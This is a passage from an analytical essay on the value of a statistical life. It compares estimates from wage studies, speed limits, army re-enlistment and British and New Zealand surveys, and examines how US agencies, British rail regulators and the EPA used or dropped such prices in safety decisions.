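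One way around these problems is to use changes in risk that are unrelated to the workers or the rest of the job. *The Heterogeneous Value of a Statistical Life* (Greenberg, Greenstone and colleagues, 2021) cites two attempts. Lee and Taylor used federal safety inspections of randomly chosen workplaces and estimated a VSL of $8.5 million to $10.6 million. Rohlfs and colleagues used changes in air bag rules and got median values of $10.6 million to $13.0 million. Both ranges are in 2019 dollars, in which the department's $14.2 million would be about $11 million. These studies are the best evidence that the American price is roughly right.

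### The 65-mile-an-hour limit

A much lower figure comes from states' decisions to raise speed limits. In 1987 Congress allowed states to raise the limit on rural interstate highways from 55 to 65 miles an hour, and 40 states did so immediately. *Using mandated speed limits to measure the value of a statistical life* (Ashenfelter and Greenstone, 2004) compares the time saved with the lives lost in 21 of those states. Speeds rose by about 2.5 miles an hour and death rates by roughly 35%, so drivers saved about 125,000 hours for each extra death. At the average wage of $12.33 an hour, that time was worth $1.54 million in 1997 dollars, or about $2.5 million in 2019 dollars.

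The $1.54 million is an upper limit on the VSL, because a state that valued preventing a death at $3 million should have refused to accept a death in exchange for $1.54 million worth of time. Ashenfelter and Greenstone also tried to estimate the VSL itself, but their estimate was very imprecise.

Simply comparing speeds with deaths would have been useless. Drivers slow down in bad weather and on dangerous roads, so faster roads did not have noticeably more deaths, and the implied value of the time saved per death was about zero. In a companion paper, *Estimating the Value of a Statistical Life* (2004), Ashenfelter and Greenstone explain that they avoided this problem by using only the changes in speed that resulted from the new limit. They compared rural interstates with similar roads where the limit stayed the same and with roads in seven states that kept the old limit.

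The weaker part of the argument is its assumption that politicians understood the trade and chose what a typical driver would have wanted. Ashenfelter and Greenstone point out that a widely circulated National Research Council report had set out the evidence in 1984, and that no state later reversed its decision. But a legislator could easily have known that faster roads kill more people without knowing how many hours drivers would save for each additional death. The ceiling also depends on the value of time. It would fall to $770,000 if drivers valued an hour on the road at half their wage, and rise if the calculation counted passengers' time as well as vehicle hours.

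### Results that never get published

The speed-limit data also show how academic journals can make the VSL look higher than it is. In the companion paper, Ashenfelter and Greenstone calculated a separate VSL for each of the 21 states, as if 21 researchers had each studied one. The estimates ranged from minus $1.12 million in Arkansas to $9.71 million in Wisconsin, a spread that chance alone could explain. The weighted average of the estimates was $1.14 million.

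Journals prefer statistically significant results, which would be unlikely to arise by chance if there were no real effect. Only the results for Colorado, Iowa and South Dakota met the usual standard for significance, and they averaged $2.31 million. If only those three had been published, readers would have thought the value was twice as high as it was.

Wage-risk studies are prone to the same problem. A researcher who finds that workers accept lower pay for more danger will probably suspect a mistake and try a different equation, but may not do so after getting a VSL of $15 million. In 2012 the economists Hristos Doucouliagos, T. D. Stanley and Margaret Giles corrected for this by examining how the published estimates varied with their precision. Their correction lowered the average VSL from wage-risk studies by 70% to 80%, which would reduce an average of $10 million to between $2 million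 and $3 million.

Viscusi disputed the size of that correction in 2018. The corrected VSL was $11.4 million when he used every estimate from studies based on the better count of workplace deaths, but $4.4 million when he used only the estimate judged best from each study. He concluded that the very large corrections came from relying on these selected estimates, because choosing a favourite result introduces bias. That explanation is reasonable, but the price still changes by a factor of 2.6 depending on which results from the same studies are averaged.

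### Soldiers who re-enlisted

The lowest modern estimate comes from a study of US Army soldiers. Greenberg and colleagues studied all 430,000 who finished their first term between 2002 and 2010 and had to decide whether to re-enlist. The army's re-enlistment bonuses varied by occupation and changed abruptly. A combat engineer could get between nothing and $18,600 for four more years, depending on when he decided. The danger changed even more. Between 2002 and 2007, as the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq intensified, an infantryman's risk of dying over four years rose from 3.5 in 1,000 to 24.6 in 1,000, while a vehicle mechanic's rose from 2.0 to 4.9.

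Greenberg and colleagues found that an extra $1,000 raised the re-enlistment rate by 0.46 percentage points, and that an extra 1 in 1,000 risk of death lowered it by about 0.26 points. The bonus needed to cancel out the extra risk was therefore

(0.26 / 0.46) × $1,000 = $565

which implies a VSL of $565,000. Across their various models, the average was between $500,000 and $900,000.

This study avoids several weaknesses of ordinary wage-risk studies. The soldiers had one employer, the army set the bonuses centrally, and Greenberg and colleagues could compare soldiers who joined in the same year, for the same job and the same length of time. Most of the soldiers had already been sent to a combat zone, so they had a good idea of the danger. Adding more information about the soldiers and their jobs barely changed the result, whereas it often changes the results of civilian studies.

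The figure is hard to apply to anyone else. People who volunteer for the army are probably less afraid of danger than most, and the VSL varied widely even within the army. At a four-year risk of 8 in 1,000, it was $370,000 for men in combat jobs and $2.8 million for men in other jobs. Youth alone does not explain the low figures, since Kniesner and Viscusi put the VSL of an 18-year-old civilian worker at $6.1 million.

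The VSL also rose steeply with risk. For men in combat jobs, it was $180,000 at a risk of 1 in 1,000 and $2.02 million at 24 in 1,000. The dead-anyway effect would raise it by only about 2% over that range. An agency that applied the VSL of soldiers facing a small risk to a much larger risk would badly underestimate the compensation they would want.

### The British survey of 1997

In 1995 several British government departments paid for another survey, hoping to avoid a problem with earlier ones, in which people's answers took too little account of the size of the risk. Researchers first had people discuss the risks in groups of five or six, then interviewed them individually, but the problem remained. They next asked what people would pay for a local safety scheme that would prevent a stated number of deaths and injuries, which made the problem slightly worse.

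In late 1997 the team tried a method that did not ask anyone to price a small risk. They interviewed 167 people about an injury that would mean two weeks in hospital and a full recovery after 18 months. On average, respondents said they would pay £5,258 for a cure that was certain to work and would need £33,746 in compensation to put up with the injury.

The team then asked them to imagine a road injury that would kill them without treatment. One treatment carried a 1 in 1,000 risk of death and would leave them with the 18-month injury. The other would restore them to normal health within days but carried a higher risk of death. The team looked for the higher risk at which each person found the two treatments equally good. The average was 41 in 1,000.

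Jones-Lee and Spackman show how to combine these answers for an imaginary person who gave the average response to every question. Given the gap between the two sums of money, her value for avoiding the injury is about twice what she would pay for the cure, or £10,516. Her value for avoiding death is larger by a factor of

(1 − 0.001) / (0.041 − 0.001) = 24.975

which gives £262,637. But the team needed the average of each person's own result, and under the same assumptions that came to £2.98 million. The calculation produces huge values for people who would accept only slightly more than a 1 in 1,000 risk. One respondent's value was over £235 million, which alone added more than £1.5 million to the average.

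Leaving out that person and one other brought the average down to £1.26 million. The median was £460,000. The team had already excluded 16 people who would accept no extra risk of death, because their answers implied an infinite price. The team told officials that any value from £750,000 to £1.25 million would be consistent with the survey. The department chose the midpoint, about 10% more than the value it was already using.

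### The dispute with Thomas and Vaughan

The team checked the survey's consistency by repeating the exercise by way of a milder injury, with two or three days in hospital. This should have given about the same value for a death. Before they removed extreme answers, the average was about eight times as high. After they removed the 15 highest, the average was still 60% to 70% higher, and the medians were about double. Jones-Lee and Spackman call this disappointing but not "grossly unreasonable", and suggest that the extra step compounded people's errors.

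Philip Thomas and Geoffrey Vaughan, safety researchers at Bristol University, thought the flaw was fatal. *Pitfalls in the application of utility functions* (Thomas and Vaughan, 2015) restates their main finding from the original data. Each respondent's answers give two estimates of what avoiding the 18-month injury was worth to that person. The two should be equal, but they were barely correlated.

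Chilton, Covey and colleagues defended their survey method in *Response to 'Testing the validity of the "value of prevented fatality"'* (2015). But they conceded, in a passage that Thomas and Vaughan quote, that there was "a definite and seemingly systematic divergence between direct and indirect estimates". They also accepted that some of the formulas implied "ridiculously low" wealth for the respondents. Jones-Lee and a colleague, Graham Loomes, then published a second defence, which discussed whether it was legitimate to work out people's wealth from their answers, and which formula to use for the 30% who would pay at least as much to avoid an injury as they would accept as compensation for it. Thomas and Vaughan replied that neither point removed the inconsistency.

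Thomas and Vaughan are more convincing here. If two ways of measuring the same person's preference give almost unrelated answers, neither is a reliable guide to that preference. But this doesn't show that the official price is too low. The University of Bristol's *Research review shows that safety is valued too low* reports a claim by Thomas and Ian Waddington that the price may need to be about ten times higher, between £16 million and £22 million. That claim needs separate evidence, and Thomas has a stake in it because he helped to develop a rival way of valuing safety. A companion briefing, *Lessons from political opinion polls*, argues that the 1997 sample was much too small. A larger sample would have reduced the effect of one £235 million answer, but it would not have made people's answers consistent.

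Britain has not replaced the survey. Thomas and Vaughan note that a 2011 report for the Department for Transport, which shared authors with the 1997 study, advised against a new full-scale survey any time soon. Boris But's *Improving our Understanding of the Cost of Injuries on the Road* (2021) reports that the method was still unchanged.

### New Zealand's new price

New Zealand did run a new survey, and its price rose from NZ$4.9 million to NZ$12.5 million in 2023. The old price came from a survey that asked about willingness to pay in five ways and got five answers, from NZ$1.4 million to NZ$2.3 million. Officials chose NZ$2 million in 1991 and adjusted it for wages each year. A 1998 survey suggested doubling the original figure to NZ$4 million, but officials rejected this, partly because they feared, as Dalvi had in Britain, that it would upset the balance between safety and travel time.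 This account of New Zealand's prices comes from *The value of safety improvements* (2023) by NZIER, an economics consultancy that had recommended the move to willingness to pay in 1989.

*Monetised benefits and costs manual (MBCM) parameter values* (Denne, Kerr and colleagues, 2023) reports the new survey. The researchers first planned to ask people to choose between routes that differed in cost, travel time and number of deaths. But in early tests, respondents either couldn't work out their own risk or assumed they were safer than other drivers. The researchers therefore asked the 7,203 people in the main survey to choose between national road programmes that differed in cost to the respondent and in the number of people killed and injured each year. On average, people would pay NZ$4.30 a year for one fewer death.

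To get a price, Denne and colleagues had to multiply NZ$4.30 by the number of people paying. The price of a death was NZ$8.1 million if each respondent was answering for a whole household, and NZ$16.9 million if each was answering only for themselves. They could not tell from the survey which was true, so the transport agency took the average.

NZIER objects that the new question doesn't measure what people would pay to reduce their own risk. Some respondents may have offered more because they enjoyed supporting a good cause, or because they forgot what else they could do with the money. They were also paying partly for the safety of strangers, which the VSL normally leaves out. The British pilot of the 1990s is another reason for caution, because asking people about numbers of deaths did not make them more sensitive to the size of the benefit. New Zealanders may value safety more than they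 did in 1991, but much of the increase could come from the new question.

### How far the results agree

This table puts the main estimates into 2019 US dollars, using the exchange rates and consumer prices of the time. The conversions are rough.

| Evidence | Price per death prevented |
|---|---|
| Wages in dangerous jobs, Thaler and Rosen | $1.3 million |
| Wages and random safety inspections | $8.5–10.6 million |
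| Air-bag rules | $10.6–13.0 million |
| State speed limits | at most $2.5 million |
| Army re-enlistment | $0.5–0.9 million |
| British survey of 1997, range given to officials | $2.0–3.3 million |
| New Zealand survey of 2021 | $5.4–11.3 million |

Some of these differences are real, because soldiers are not typical drivers and Americans are richer than Britons. But the American official price is more than four times the British one, and incomes don't differ by nearly that much. Most of the evidence puts the price in the millions, well above what most people earn in a lifetime, but it doesn't settle whether an American regulator should use $4 million or $14 million.

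An error of that size makes little difference to most road building. NZIER cites a review of 24 New Zealand transport projects in which safety accounted for about 2% of the benefits and time savings for about 80%. Tripling the price of a death would raise the total benefits of such a project by about 4%, which would change the decision only if the project was already close to break-even.

The error matters more for measures whose main purpose is safety. If the right American price were about $4.7 million, a third of the present $14.2 million, regulators would be wrong to approve any measure that cost between those amounts per death prevented. On Ford's figures, the fuel-leak standard it opposed in 1973 would still pass at half the current price but narrowly fail at a third.

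Larger errors can keep an obvious safety measure off the roads for years. In the late 1980s New Zealand valued a death at NZ$235,000, based on the victim's lost earnings, and its analysts could not justify median barriers on Auckland's motorways despite a series of well-publicised head-on crashes. The 1991 price came from a poor survey, but it was more than eight times higher and made the barriers much easier to justify.

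## Whether the price decides which deaths are prevented

A mistaken price does harm only if officials act on it. In the United States, Congress can order a safety rule whatever it costs, and agencies also adopt or reject rules for other reasons. Five transport decisions, and a change of method at the EPA in January 2026, give some idea of how often officials follow the calculation.

### Automatic braking

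In 2024 NHTSA set a standard for automatic emergency braking on all new cars and light trucks. The system senses when the vehicle is about to hit another vehicle or a pedestrian, and applies the brakes if the driver hasn't braked or hasn't braked hard enough. About 90% of new vehicles already had some version of the technology, but the standard requires systems that work at higher speeds and can detect pedestrians in the dark.

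In NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, the agency estimated what the standard would achieve over the lifetime of one year's new vehicles. It graded injuries from 1 (minor) to 5 (critical) and gave each grade its own price:

| Severity | Number prevented | Value of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury, grade 1 | 20,538 | $66,071 | $1.36 billion |
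| Injury, grade 2 | 2,976 | $504,776 | $1.50 billion |
| Injury, grade 3 | 689 | $2,172,806 | $1.50 billion |
| Injury, grade 4 | 94 | $3,825,873 | $0.36 billion |
| Injury, grade 5 | 24 | $6,414,626 | $0.15 billion |
| Death | 362 | $11,937,313 | $4.32 billion |
| Total | | | $9.19 billion |

The value of a death is slightly above the department's VSL ($11.6 million in 2020 dollars) because it also covers costs such as medical care.

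Carmakers pay for the equipment when they build the car, but the benefits arrive over years of driving, so the agency discounted them. The $9.19 billion in benefits falls to $7.61 billion when discounted at 3% a year, and to $6.18 billion at 7%. The cost is $354 million, or around $23 per vehicle. Most of it is for better software, and the rest pays for a second sensor on the 5% of vehicles that need one. Subtracting the cost leaves a net benefit of $7.26 billion at the 3% rate or $5.82 billion at 7%.

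Injuries make up more than half the benefits, but the standard would have passed without them. At the 7% discount rate, the 362 deaths count as 243, so the standard costs about $1.5 million per death prevented, well below even the British price.

Congress had ordered a rule in the 2021 infrastructure law, and NHTSA acknowledged that it had to issue one, so the calculation didn't determine whether there would be a rule. NHTSA could choose how strict to make it, and considered leaving out pedestrians, protecting them only in daylight, and adding a test for turning vehicles. It expected the rule to prevent 362 deaths, 238 of them among pedestrians.

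The standard took effect in July 2024, but carmakers do not have to meet it yet. On 24 November 2026 the agency proposed moving the deadline for major carmakers from September 2029 to September 2031. NHTSA's administrator says in *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". In preliminary tests, 2025 models had trouble avoiding collisions at high speed and in poor light. A road safety group quoted in Perez (2026), *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, called the delay unnecessary and dangerous.

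Carmakers have kept a voluntary promise to fit basic automatic braking to nearly all new vehicles, according to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026). But the promise covers only low speeds, and NHTSA found that the vast majority of deaths and injuries happen above 25 miles an hour.

If no vehicle met the standard early, a two-year delay would result in 724 more deaths over the lifetimes of the affected vehicles. The true number is probably lower, because some carmakers will comply early and because a standard prevents no deaths if cars can't meet it. No plausible price for a death would settle the dispute, which is about whether cars can meet the standard.

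### Two rules that failed the test

On 12 September 2008 a commuter train passed a red signal at Chatsworth, in Los Angeles, and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. Within weeks Congress ordered railroads to install positive train control on main lines that carry passengers or certain toxic chemicals. The system stops a train automatically if its driver misses a signal or goes too fast.

The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), the rail safety regulator, had supported the technology for years. But when it amended the rule in 2012, the FRA said it had repeatedly concluded that the safety benefits alone couldn't justify making railroads install it. *Positive Train Control Systems* (2010), the FRA's original rule, estimated 20-year costs of $9.5 billion and safety benefits of $440 million at a 7% discount rate, or $13.2 billion and $674 million at 3%. Each dollar spent would therefore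 bring about five cents in safety benefits.

At the time, the department valued a death at about $6 million. The rule would have broken even only at a price of roughly $120 million, or more if some of the benefits came from preventing things other than deaths and injuries, such as damage to trains. GAO, Congress's audit office, reported the FRA's finding that costs outweighed safety benefits, and noted that railroads might also get business benefits from the equipment. Jerry Ellig, an economist at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, looked through the congressional hearings and committee reports on the law and found no analysis of the costs and benefits of what he called a $12.5 billion mandate.

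Spending $9.5 billion on measures that cost $6 million per death prevented would have saved nearly 1,600 lives. Without the order from Congress, the railroads would not have spent the money on highway barriers, so the 1,600 is not a count of deaths the order caused. The railroads finished installing the system in December 2020.

Rear-view cameras came closer to passing a cost-benefit test. In 2008 Congress told NHTSA to improve what drivers can see behind them, in a law named after Cameron Gulbransen, a two-year-old whose father had accidentally backed over him. NHTSA responded in 2014 by requiring cameras in essentially all new cars from 2018. Sunstein, who worked at the White House while NHTSA was preparing the rule, gave the official figures in Claims Journal's *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of Making Safer Cars* (2014). The cameras would cost between $546 million and $620 million, and the benefits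 would be between $265 million and $396 million. Even the lowest cost is $150 million more than the highest benefit. The department also gave high estimates of $595 million for the benefits, $49 million more than the lowest cost, and $924 million for the costs.

NHTSA called cameras the "most cost-effective" systems for meeting the need Congress had specified. That supports choosing cameras over other devices, but it doesn't show that any device was worth its cost. In the Federal Register, the agency also cited benefits it had not priced, such as sparing parents the experience of killing their own child.

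Sunstein (2024) gives another reason to doubt the official total. People who have never used a camera may not know how much it would improve their driving, so their willingness to pay for one could be too low. He notes that NHTSA endorsed the rule again in 2018, under a president of the other party. The argument is reasonable for cameras, which also make parking easier. But an agency could make a similar argument for almost any unfamiliar device, so it needs evidence that people value the device more once they have it.

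### Cargo pilots

Congress told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to write new rules on pilot fatigue after a crash near Buffalo in 2009 killed 50 people. The agency's December 2011 rule limits how long passenger pilots can work and requires more rest between shifts. ISHN's *FAA issues new rules to prevent pilot fatigue* reports that the agency estimated a cost of $297 million and benefits of $247 million to $470 million. The benefits are below the cost at the low end of that range and well above it at the high end.

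The FAA left out pilots who fly only cargo. In the Federal Register, it described the provisions it had dropped from its proposal as "either overly costly or impractical". Covering cargo flights would have cost $306 million, while avoiding one fatal cargo crash would have been worth between $20.35 million and $32.55 million, depending on how many crew were on board. The rule would have had to prevent between nine and 15 fatal cargo crashes to break even.

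A pilots' union representing UPS crews sued, and the court put the case on hold while the FAA redid its analysis. The new estimates further weakened the argument for including cargo pilots. The FAA (2014) estimated that including them would cost about $452 million and produce benefits worth about $3 million, or $10 million in its high estimate. Even with the high estimate, the agency would have had to value the benefits at 45 times as much to justify the cost. It kept the exclusion, and the court upheld it in 2016.

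The agency priced a cargo pilot's death the same as a passenger's. The difference came from the number of people on board, because a rested passenger pilot may save a hundred people, while a rested cargo pilot may save only the crew and anyone the plane would have hit on the ground.

The union's president, Robert Travis, objected to using the method at all. In Occupational Health & Safety's *FAA Rejects Call to Expand Rest Rule to Cargo Operators* (2012), he says Congress did not intend the agency to address fatigue "only if the price-is-right". AVweb's *FAA Affirms Cargo Airlines Exempt From Safety Rule* reports that other pilot groups wanted the agency to rely on the science of fatigue, and that the FAA insisted it could consider all appropriate factors. Fatigue research can show that a cargo pilot gets as tired as a passenger pilot, but it can't determine how much an airline should spend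 to prevent it. The pilots' better argument was that the exemption was unfair, because two people doing the same job now had different legal protection from exhaustion.

The price most clearly helped decide who got protection in the case of cargo pilots. Congress ordered a fatigue rule without specifying whether it should cover them, and the FAA decided by comparing costs with benefits.

### Infants on aircraft

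American airlines let children under two travel on a parent's lap. A White House commission recommended in 1996 that every small child have a safety seat, but the FAA decided against requiring one. According to the Associated Press's *FAA Decides Children Under 2 Won't Need Plane Tickets* (2005), the agency had counted nine deaths of children under two in plane crashes since 1978 and said safety seats could have prevented three deaths in 25 years.

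The agency's main argument doesn't depend on a price for a death. A child in a safety seat needs a ticket, and some families who had to buy one would drive instead. Driving is much more dangerous per mile than flying, and the whole family would be in the car. The FAA's *Update of Safety Benefits & Tradeoffs* estimated that requiring seats would cause a net increase of 72 transport deaths over the period it studied. The FAA (2011) argued that one could conclude otherwise only by believing that fares don't affect how families travel or that roads are as safe as planes.

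Some families would almost certainly drive, but it is hard to know how many. *Tips from Other Journals* summarises a study by Newman and colleagues, which estimated that seats would prevent about 0.4 deaths a year, and that extra road deaths would cancel this out once somewhere between 5% and 10% of the families switched to driving. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, has long favoured requiring the seats and doubts that so many families would switch.

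Even if nobody switched to driving, the seats would fail a cost-benefit test by a wide margin. Newman and colleagues calculated that each extra dollar on the price of a round trip would add $6.4 million to the cost per death prevented. If the extra fare were $100, preventing one death would cost $640 million. The argument about driving was easier to defend in public, because the FAA could say it was protecting children without mentioning what their lives were worth.

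The FAA (2005) made it easier for parents to use child seats voluntarily by allowing more kinds of restraint on board, and many airlines offered half-price tickets for infants. These measures help families who want a seat, without causing other families to drive instead, but some children still fly on laps.

### When the EPA stopped pricing deaths

For years the EPA estimated how many deaths its air pollution rules would prevent and multiplied the number by its VSL. It stopped doing this for fine particles (often called soot) and ozone in an analysis released on 12 January 2026, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations* (2026). Long-term exposure to these pollutants is linked to heart disease, lung disease and early death.

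The analysis accompanied a rule on turbines, mostly in gas-burning power plants. WBHM's *The EPA is changing how it considers the costs and benefits* reports that the rule weakened limits on their pollution. The change in method would apply to every proposal from the agency's air office, including the planned repeal of greenhouse gas limits for power plants, according to an internal email described in The New York Times' *E.P.A. to Stop Considering Lives Saved by Limiting Air Pollution* (2026).

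The EPA said its earlier analyses had given the public "a false sense of precision", especially now that the air is cleaner and the effects of further cuts are less certain. The Republic quotes the agency as complaining that it had published specific estimates without ranges or other qualifications. The agency said it would keep estimating emissions and would resume pricing their effects once it was "confident enough in the modeling". Arnold & Porter's *Cost Benefit Analysis in Clean Air Act Rulemaking* (2026) adds that the EPA said it was considering alternative techniques in the meantime.

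Uncertainty about how many people soot kills is a reason to publish a wide range of benefit estimates. *EPA moves to stop considering economic benefits of cleaner air* reports that the agency's 2024 analysis of an earlier version of the turbine rule put the health benefits at $27 million to $92 million a year. That range may have been too narrow, but the agency could have widened it. Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* defends the older methods, including the VSL, and criticises the new analysis for considering only the rule's costs to industry.

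Suppose a filter requirement would cost power companies $50 million and prevent five deaths each year. At $14.2 million per death, the benefits are $71 million, so the requirement passes because they exceed the cost by $21 million. Without a price, the analysis would compare $50 million with some tons of soot. An official could still decide that the soot matters more, but would have to do so without knowing how many people it would kill.

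Leaving out the number of deaths does more damage than leaving out the price. If the EPA distrusts the VSL, it could publish a range of deaths beside the cost, as Hitch and McKean wanted analysts to do for bomber crews. Reporting tons of pollution is a poor substitute, because few readers can estimate deaths from tonnage.

The unpriced deaths therefore added nothing to the EPA's published totals. It is harder to show that they counted for less in the decision, because an administration that wanted looser limits might have weakened the limits even if the deaths had been priced. Leaving out a price also doesn't always reduce a benefit's influence. NHTSA cited the unpriced grief of parents to support a camera rule whose priced benefits were less than its costs. When a death has no price, its influence on a decision depends more on what officials already want to do.

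Courts might not force the EPA to go back. Jeff Holmstead, who ran its air office under President George W. Bush, told NPR that the agency has to consider both costs and benefits but that courts have not told it how. His law firm, Bracewell (2026), reported the remark.

### Rule, guide or justification

If regulators treated the VSL as a strict rule, they would adopt every measure whose benefits exceeded its costs and reject every other. The official estimates for the transport rules give these benefits for each dollar of cost:

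| Measure | Benefit per dollar of cost | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic braking | $17–22 | Adopted, delay proposed |
| Rest rules for passenger pilots | $0.80–1.60 | Adopted |
| Rear-view cameras | $0.40–0.70 | Adopted |
| Automatic train-stopping systems | $0.05 | Adopted |
| Rest rules for cargo pilots | $0.01–0.02 | Rejected |

Two of the five outcomes break the rule, and Congress had ordered the agency to act in both cases. Congress had also ordered the braking standard, which would have passed anyway. The cargo exclusion is the only outcome in the table that cost-benefit analysis clearly settled.

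An error in the price would change only some of these results. The evidence on what people will pay is consistent with an American price about a third of the present one, and some critics think official prices are several times too low. If the benefits scale with the price, tripling it would make the cameras pass, and cutting it to a third would make the rest rules for passenger pilots fail. Neither change would alter the result for braking, train control or cargo pilots, where the number of deaths and the cost of the equipment matter far more than the price.

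Some critics suspect that officials choose a rule first and then use the VSL to justify it. The train and camera rules are evidence against this, because the agencies published calculations unfavorable to their own rules. An agency that only wanted to justify its choice would have used a more favorable number or published none. The EPA's decision fits the suspicion better, since the agency stopped pricing deaths in the same document that loosened the limits, though its motives can only be inferred.

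The VSL works best as a guide, and agencies tend to follow it when Congress leaves them a choice. It probably has more influence than a list of famous rules suggests, because a measure that fails the cost-benefit test may never be formally proposed. For example, the FRA wanted a train control system but declined for years to require it because the benefits were too small, and did so only when Congress told it to.

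## Whether a price per death can cover disasters

Congress ordered train-stopping equipment within weeks of the Chatsworth crash, which killed 25 people at once. About 100 people die on American roads on an average day without any such response. Cost-benefit analysis treats a 1 in 100 chance of an accident that kills 100 people as equal to one certain death. Catastrophe aversion is the view that the small chance of the large accident is worse, and more generally that one large accident is worse than many small ones that kill the same number of people.

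An agency can act on this view by paying more per death to prevent large accidents, as British Rail did from 1994. According to Jones-Lee and Spackman, British Rail used the road price of £715,330 for accidents over which passengers had some control, such as falls from platforms, and £2 million where many people were in danger and could do little about it. Suppose it could afford either new signals that would prevent four deaths in collisions or platform work that would prevent ten deaths from falls. It would value the signals at £8 million and the platform work at about £7.2 million, so it would choose the signals even though the platform work would prevent six more deaths.

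### Keeney's result

*Equity and Public Risk* (1980), by the decision analyst Ralph Keeney, shows that catastrophe aversion conflicts with a wish to spread risk fairly.

Imagine two workers, Ann and Ben. Under the first plan Ann will certainly die and Ben is safe. Under the second, each faces a separate 50% risk. The second plan is fairer, and the average number of deaths is still one. But there is now a 25% chance that nobody dies, a 50% chance that one of them dies and a 25% chance that both do. If u(n) is how good it is for n people to die, someone who judges plans only by the number of deaths and prefers the fairer one must believe that

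¼u(0) + ½u(1) + ¼u(2) > u(1)

which simplifies to u(0) + u(2) > 2u(1). Such a person would rather gamble on no deaths or two than accept one for certain. A catastrophe-averse person believes the opposite, that the second death adds more harm than the first. Nobody can consistently believe both.

The same thing happens with smaller risks. If Ann alone bears a 2% risk, the two workers can't both die, but if each bears a separate 1% risk, both will die in one case in 10,000.

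A coin toss could decide which of the two takes the fatal job, so that each has a 50% risk but they never both die. This is fairer than choosing Ann, but a count of deaths can't show that, because one person dies either way. Keeney and Winkler (1985), in *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks*, therefore treat the fairness of the risks beforehand separately from the fairness of the deaths afterwards. An agency that values both can dislike large accidents and still want to share risk equally, but it needs more information than a count of deaths.

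Surveys can test whether the public is averse to catastrophes. One survey, described in *Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results* (1982), asked people to compare the certain death of one unknown person in a group with separate small risks to everyone in it. Most people's answers showed catastrophe aversion.

### What British passengers wanted

Later British research, which asked about actual kinds of accident, found the reverse. After a fire at King's Cross Underground station killed 31 people in 1987, London Underground paid for a study of how much its passengers valued safety. Large accidents mattered to the company because about half of all Underground deaths were likely to occur in accidents that killed ten or more people.

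In early 1994 researchers asked 30 groups of people who used both the Underground and cars whether they agreed that 25 to 30 deaths in one Underground accident were worse than the same number in separate accidents. Of the participants, 20% agreed and 67% disagreed. When the researchers then described two schemes that cost the same and would each prevent 25 to 30 deaths over 25 years, 46% chose the scheme for small accidents, 23% chose the one for large accidents, and the rest thought them equally good.

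People who had a preference also said how many deaths the other scheme would have to prevent to be just as good. On average, they valued a death in a large accident at 0.98 times a death in a small one. The researchers later decided that they had averaged the answers badly. If half of a group values A at twice B and the other half values B at twice A, the average ratio is 1.25 whether it is calculated as A to B or B to A, although the group is evenly split. With a method that avoids this flaw, the figure fell from 0.98 to 0.79.

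Jones-Lee and Loomes (1995), in *Scale and Context Effects in the Valuation of Transport Safety*, concluded that the risk of large accidents did not justify paying more for safety on the Underground than on the roads. But some respondents doubted that money could prevent large accidents, because the causes are so hard to predict, and they may have rejected paying to prevent them for that reason.

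A real disaster hardly changed people's views on whether rail safety should come before road safety. In a 1998 study, 20% of respondents thought the possibility of large accidents was a good reason to put rail first. The following year, a collision at Ladbroke Grove, near London's Paddington station, killed 31 people. When researchers repeated the study in 2000 with more regular rail users, the figure was 23%. In 2003 the rail industry dropped its higher price per death and adopted the road price for every accident.

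*Responsibility, scale and the valuation of rail safety* (Covey, Robinson and colleagues, 2010) reports on a 2006 survey of nearly 3,000 people, some face to face and some online. Respondents did not value preventing a death significantly more when the accident killed several people. The premium for a large collision caused by signal failure was 18%, compared with British Rail's 180%.

Michael Jones-Lee worked on all these studies, so they are not independent. They are still better evidence about transport than the 1982 result, because their questions covered accidents that respondents could picture and compared equal numbers of deaths. They provide little evidence about accidents that kill thousands, and none about human extinction.

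Large accidents can do harm beyond the deaths, for example by frightening people away from trains or forcing a town to evacuate. An agency can estimate those costs and add them to the total without changing the price of a death.

### Limits on risk

The main alternative to a price is a risk threshold, a level of risk that a regulator declares unacceptable or tolerable without first pricing each death. For large accidents, regulators often draw a curve showing how often accidents may kill N or more people. The Dutch guideline for hazardous plants allows an accident that kills ten or more people once in 100,000 years, and one that kills 100 or more once in 10 million years. The guideline therefore requires accidents with ten times as many deaths to be 100 times as rare, while a regulator without catastrophe aversion would require them to be ten times as rare.

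Britain's Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety regulator, has used a single point instead of a curve. It treats an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if it is more likely than 1 in 5,000 a year. At that frequency, an accident that kills 50 causes an average of 0.01 deaths a year, and preventing them is worth about £24,000 a year at the official British price. A plant above the limit may have to spend far more than that to get below it.

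Aviation engineers work to a limit of about one failure per billion flight hours for each fault that could destroy an aircraft. They derived it from the accident record, in which serious accidents had happened about once per million hours and faults in aircraft systems had caused about a tenth of them, or one per 10 million hours. The engineers assumed, as a convenient guess, that an aircraft has about 100 faults that could destroy it, and divided that rate equally among them. The limit is the same for a 50-seat aircraft and a 500-seat one, so it is not a judgement about how much to spend per death.

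Thresholds usually leave a range of risks that are tolerable but still worth reducing, and regulators need a price to weigh risks in that range. British employers must take any reasonably practicable safety measure. Under a 1949 court ruling on the death of a coal miner, that includes every measure whose cost is not in "gross disproportion" to the reduction in risk. A railway must decide what the reduction is worth to judge whether the cost is disproportionate.

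Rail inspectors have used these rules of thumb, which Jones-Lee and Spackman report. The last column applies them to the current British price of £2.41 million:

| Situation | Cost allowed, as a multiple of the benefit | Cost allowed per death prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk to each person, no wider harm to society | 1 to 2 | £2.4–4.8 million |
| Low risk to each person, some wider harm | 3 | £7.2 million |
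| High risk to each person | 3 to 10 | £7.2–24 million |

Jones-Lee and Spackman would abolish the multiples, because officials now value a death at about 40 times as much, after inflation, as they did in the 1950s, and because a 1954 judgment left out the word "gross". Their objection is a good one, since a multiple helped make up for everything officials omitted when they counted only lost output, but the current price already reflects how much people want to avoid death.

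### Aircraft fuel tanks

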